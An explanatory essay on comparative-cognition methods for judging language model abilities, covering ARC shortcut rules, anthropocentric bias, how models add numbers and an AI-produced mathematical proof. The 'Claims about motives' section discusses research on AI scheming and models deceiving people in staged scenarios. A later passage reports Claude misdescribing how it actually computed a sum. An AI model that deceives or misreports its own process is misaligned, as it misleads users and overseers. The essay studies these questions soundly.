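| | Puzzles correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
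| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

People gave the intended rule in 91 per cent of their classified answers, which is the source of Mitchell's comparison of roughly 90 per cent for people with 70 per cent for models. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If every unclassified human rule were a shortcut, people would be about level with o3, but that is unlikely, as most of those rules may just have been badly worded.

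People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take some of the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. They reply that they are disputing the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction. The evidence against that assumption is good.

The unintended rules can still be complicated. For a puzzle about extracting a repeated pattern, o3 gave a five-step procedure that removed background cells and looked for the shortest repeating unit, first along each row and then down the rows. A person could describe the pattern in a few words. The procedure is "lower" only in that it works with cells and colours and uses no concept of an object.

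When the models worked from images, a score based only on finished grids would instead have missed some of their ability to find the rule. The highest-scoring model, o3, got 29 per cent of grids correct but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. Gemini got 6 per cent of grids correct and stated the intended rule for 24 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects in slightly the wrong place.

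### From a stated rule to the process behind it

These conclusions depend on whether a stated rule describes how the model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid the model had produced, whether or not the grid was correct, and found a match in more than 90 per cent of cases. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell takes this as evidence that the rules faithfully describe the model's process.

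A model's stated rule is some evidence of how it found its answer, particularly where an odd rule goes with an equally odd grid. But the model could have found the answer in some other way and then written a rule to fit it. On a subset of 48 test items, each model gave the same type of rule in all three attempts only about 55 per cent of the time, so one stated rule may not reflect a settled strategy.

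A better check is to change something that the stated rule relies on. If models use the digits as numbers, replacing the digits with symbols should lower their accuracy. Beger and colleagues tried this with a later model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 per cent in another. The drop suggests that the digits helped, perhaps because the model had trained on puzzles in that format. But GPT-5.2 solved about two-thirds of the puzzles without them, so reliance on digits can't account for most of its success.

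### Newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 ARC puzzles. Those three produced the correct grid 84 to 89 per cent of the time. Each model also had to use the rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
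- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

Depending on the model, only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles passed all five tests. On 50 newly written puzzles, the range was 1 to 8 per cent.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a pass on all five tests, since a solver with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The researchers made a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and one test repeated five times did so in 20.2 per cent. Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability, and changing the task adds a few more. Nobody has measured how often people would pass all five.

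*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time on the ARC puzzles. This low figure is mostly to be expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The result still matters for the ConceptARC study because it shows that a model can state a rule correctly and then fail to use it in a separate session.

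Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, which makes a model less likely to pass by luck. They tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. A shortcut that works on some grids would produce this pattern, but so could occasional errors in applying the right rule. A model that used the right rule but had a one-in-ten chance of error on each grid would solve all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

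Mondorf and colleagues then recorded Qwen's internal activity after it had read the examples, and compared the activity for different puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce more similar activity than puzzles that required different operations. This was true in 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 per cent, and in 72 per cent when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent something more abstract than the look of the grids, even though it often fails to apply a rule consistently. The researchers have not shown that it uses these representations to produce its answers, which would require altering the activity and seeing whether the answers change.

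Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the scores may already be out of date.

### Claims about motives

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers credited their animals with too many human traits, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. A model that deceives someone in a staged scenario may be following a cue in its instructions or continuing a familiar kind of story. Researchers can test the first possibility by removing the cue, and the second by changing the story but keeping the incentive to deceive. Precautions are worth taking before the answer is known, because a deceptive act can do the same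 harm whether or not a lasting goal lies behind it. The explanation still matters for prevention, because rewording the instructions may be enough if a cue caused the deception, but it would not remove a goal that the model carries from one situation to another.

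## When the rule leads to denying real abilities

Morgan's Canon guards against overestimating the abilities of an animal or a model, but not against underestimating them. A researcher who follows it can still mistake failure on a badly designed test for proof that an ability is missing.

Early studies concluded that dogs lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects, but later studies using other measures suggest that they have it. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes the early test. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs were bad at finding the treat because the container distracted them and they tracked it instead.

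### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers make similar mistakes about language models. They start by distinguishing a system's performance on a test from its competence, meaning its capacity to do well under fair conditions. A student can perform well without being competent by cheating, and a competent student may perform badly because of nerves.

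Anthropocentric bias means denying an ability to a non-human system because it fails or succeeds in a way humans do not. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms:

- Auxiliary oversight is overlooking the possibility that a model failed because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question. For example, a model that can reason by analogy might still fail a letter-string puzzle because it cannot count positions in a list.
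- Mechanistic chauvinism is assuming that a method cannot be a general solution because it differs from the human one. For example, someone might deny that a model can add, even though its method works on new sums, because people add differently.

Someone who avoids the second error can still judge some methods better than others. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) judge a method by how general it is. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum that was not in the table.

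They also claim that people who study language models reason in only one direction, from failure to lack of competence. This is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's complaint that AI researchers treat high scores as proof of ability. Both habits probably exist, and Mitchell's fifth principle, which separates competence from performance, already applies to both. Her example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* is the psychologist Jean Piaget, who saw that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later psychologists argued that the infants do know, but forget to search or cannot yet coordinate the movements. Mitchell makes the same allowance for models that stated the right ConceptARC rule from an image but drew the wrong grid.

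### Obstacles unrelated to the ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for hidden knowledge of grammar in 13 models. They tested each model in two ways on pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one test, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and had it answer 1 or 2. In the other, they checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, without asking it a question.

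The models generally did better on the second test. Two model families, Pythia and OLMo, scored barely above chance when Hu and Frank asked them the question. In most of the other families, the gap between the tests was smaller for larger models. To answer the question, a model has to know the grammar, understand what it is being asked, and match its answer to a number.

This is good evidence that the smaller models had learned grammar they could not report. None of the 13 models had received the further training that teaches a model to answer questions, so the gap may be smaller in the models most people use. The right test also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to ask a model whether a sentence is correct needs to know how well it answers, regardless of the probabilities it assigns.

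Arithmetic has a less obvious obstacle. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together. The model treats each token as a single symbol, so it may not receive the separate digits of a common number such as 99 or 100. If the software splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but leaves 567 whole, 123 counts tens while 567 counts units, and the model has to learn how they line up. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz report that models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem. A researcher who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model has no grasp of numbers.

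A model may also need more computation than a test allows. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With only the amount of processing changed, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

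A model's defender could blame any failure on an obstacle of this kind, but if the explanation is right, performance should improve once the obstacle is removed. The counting explanation for the letter-string failures passed this test for Llama but not for Claude.

### Comparisons with an idealised human

A fair test also needs a realistic idea of what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging other minds against an inflated picture of human thought "anthropofabulation". Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* gives examples from research on apes. In some experiments, children were tested on the lap of a caregiver they knew, and chimpanzees with strangers on the other side of a plastic screen. Comparing their results assumes that the comfortable setting didn't help the children.

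Buckner thinks critics of AI make a similar mistake when they object that image-recognition systems need millions of pictures, while a child can learn what a new toy is from one encounter. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. Buckner argues that the brain also replays experiences during sleep, which could bring the total to tens of thousands of views. This is a fair correction, though many of those views are nearly identical. It doesn't remove the difference for language models, which train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

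Another dispute concerns image-recognition systems, which can label a panda as a gibbon after a change to the picture too small for people to notice. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz compare such failures to Clever Hans, because the errors suggest that the system relies on superficial textures and patterns. Buckner replies that the systems must always choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from a list, they could often guess which labels a system had given to apparently meaningless images. This makes the system's answers to those images seem less alien, but it does not explain the panda error, because people still recognise the panda easily.

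Buckner proposes applying Morgan's Canon to people as well. If a habit could explain how a student solved a puzzle, the researcher should not assume that the student reasoned and the model didn't.

### What would refute a simpler explanation

Even a fair test cannot settle a dispute if one side will not accept the result. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) describes how a sceptic starts out convinced that a certain kind of being cannot have an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic redescribes it as imitation.

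Gilestro, a neurobiologist, finds the same pattern in how people responded to Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. Eighteen prominent men examined her and confirmed that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", and no poem could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that the comparison concerns only the form of the argument, and that the wrongs of slavery have no equivalent in debates about AI.

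Gilestro asks sceptics to say what evidence would change their minds. The answer has to meet three conditions:

1. It describes a test that someone could actually run.
2. The same result would count as evidence of the ability in a human or an animal.
3. The sceptic commits to it before seeing the result.

Approximate retrieval can meet these conditions, because it predicts that a model will fail on problems unlike anything in its training data. The claim that a model "only imitates reasoning" can meet them only if the sceptic adds what real reasoning would do differently. Gilestro also uses the preference for simpler theories against the sceptic. If "real understanding" makes no difference to what a system does or how it works inside, a simpler theory would leave it out.

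This is a good argument against sceptics who make no predictions, but not against scepticism in general. Gilestro accepts that a model's lack of a body or of lasting goals may matter, and that replacing a flawed benchmark can be reasonable. If a system answers questions about diagrams without seeing them, it is fair to ask for a new test. People who claim to have found an ability should likewise say in advance which failures would count against it.

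In *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, the philosopher Aliya Dewey thinks a field can do well without the neutrality that Fitzpatrick's Evidentialism requires of every researcher. She argues that the Canon is biased towards finding differences between humans and animals, and that a rival approach, which starts from the human explanation, has the opposite bias. She sees no way for individual researchers to show that their own bias is the better one, but she thinks the field benefits from having both because each side has a motive to find the other's mistakes.

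In one of Dewey's examples, young male primates avoid being seen by dominant males while the young males are mating. They may have learned that a dominant male's gaze is often followed by a beating, or they may understand that he will attack if he sees them. Whenever supporters of one explanation produce evidence, supporters of the other find a way to explain it, and both then have to look for a better test.

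The dispute over infants and helpers supports Dewey, since a rival group found the bounce that the original researchers had missed. But competition helps only if each side accepts results that go against it, which requires something like Gilestro's conditions. Both sides also need to be rewarded, and Mitchell complains that people who offer killjoy explanations of AI, which replace an exciting account of a behaviour with a duller one, are often called "AI deniers".

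### How a language model adds two numbers

Addition is a useful case because researchers can look inside a model as it works. In several models, they have found neither a table of memorised sums nor the column-by-column method taught in schools.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models on short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They recorded a model's internal activity on a second problem, such as 21 + 17, and copied one piece of it at a time into the model's run on the first. A piece mattered if copying it shifted the model towards the second problem's answer. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to explain most of the model's success.

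Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the score of every number in that range. No such rule finds the answer alone, but several together can. If a second rule raises the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raises the scores of numbers from 155 to 165, only 158, the correct answer, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

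Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a similar process in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the answer was near 92. Another responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and favoured answers ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

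When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes another calculation, in which Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps leading to it. Models' accounts of their own methods therefore need checking, including the rules they stated in the ConceptARC study.

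Some small networks have learned a way to add that is even less like ours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it with a clock. On a clock face with 100 hours, a hand that starts at zero and turns by 36 hours and then by 59 points to 95. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on the face, so one clock gives only a rough answer. The network uses several clocks whose hands turn at different rates, and the right answer is the one that fits them all.

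| Method | How it adds 36 and 59 | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Recalls 95 | Sums that are not in the table |
| School method | Adds 6 and 9, carries the 1, adds the tens | Long sums, if it loses track of a carry |
| Combined rules | Finds a number near 92 that ends in 5 | Numbers outside the range the rules cover |
| Clocks | Turns several hands by 36 and then by 59 | Numbers too large for the clocks to tell apart |

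Researchers disagree about how ordinary language models add numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists evidence for a clock method, combined rules and a system that handles each digit separately. These accounts may overlap, since a clock with ten hours tracks the last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models develop similar wave-like representations of numbers, which a clock method could use. In models trained only on addition, whether these representations appear depends on how the software splits numbers into tokens.

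It is hard to say whether any of this is "lower" than the school method. Each rule in the bag looks like a learned association, but the school method also depends on memorised facts, since most adults simply remember that 6 and 9 make 15. People who estimate a sum and then work out its last digit do something close to what Claude does. The bag of rules also has more parts than the school method, so on that measure it is the more complex explanation.

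It is more useful to ask how widely the method works. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about things that come in cycles, which suggests that what it learned is not tied to written sums. But *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model, trained further on arithmetic, whose accuracy collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those it had trained on. Better internal representations of the numbers did not solve the problem. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, that model has only a limited ability to add, because its method stops working on longer numbers, which would count equally against a person. A larger model that can write out its steps or run code may get past this limit.

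### The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Addition is easy to examine, but we learn little about the most advanced models from it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, produced by one of its unreleased models, that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. On a cube, for example, getting from one corner to any other along the edges takes at most three steps. The conjecture held that the maximum number of steps needed on any polytope is bounded by some polynomial in its number of faces and dimensions. The model proved that for some families of polytopes, this maximum grows faster than any polynomial.

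As with the unit distance problem, there was no known answer to retrieve. The mathematician Gil Kalai had led an open online project in 2010 that tried to settle the question either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, welcomes the result as major progress. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not bet either way. She had not read the proof but accepted it because it had been checked by Lean, a program that would have rejected a faulty argument however fluent it was.

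The model also could not have found the answer by trying small examples; it needed a general argument. Huiberts reports, relying on an AI system for the figure, that the smallest shape in the proof has a number of dimensions written as 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros.

The model may still have combined known techniques, which is a looser kind of retrieval. Human mathematicians do this too, so that alone would not diminish the achievement. Search may also have played a large part, since a proof-checking program can reject thousands of failed attempts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the work took, what instructions the model received or how much people steered it. But there are far too many possible 57-page texts for a blind search to work.

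The disproof is therefore strong evidence of mathematical reasoning, meaning the ability to find a long chain of valid steps to a new conclusion. A sceptic who had named such a proof in advance as the test should now concede the point. Morgan allowed explanations that appeal to a higher ability when there is independent evidence of it, so reasoning may also be used to explain how the same model solves other mathematical problems.

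Whether the model also understands the proof depends on what "understands" means. If it means being able to use the ideas flexibly, researchers could test for it by removing an assumption and asking which step fails, planting an error for the model to find, or asking it to adapt the construction to a related problem. If it means having a conscious grasp of the ideas, the proof provides little evidence, because it would be equally valid if the model had no such grasp.

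The result is also weak evidence of reliability, because one proof shows that a system can solve a problem of this difficulty, but not how often it fails at others. In a notice about an earlier batch of AI-written mathematics, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Unformalized results are those that nobody has put into a form a computer can check. Most everyday tasks, such as summarising a contract or giving medical advice, have no equivalent of Lean to catch mistakes, so researchers have to measure a model's error rate on them directly.
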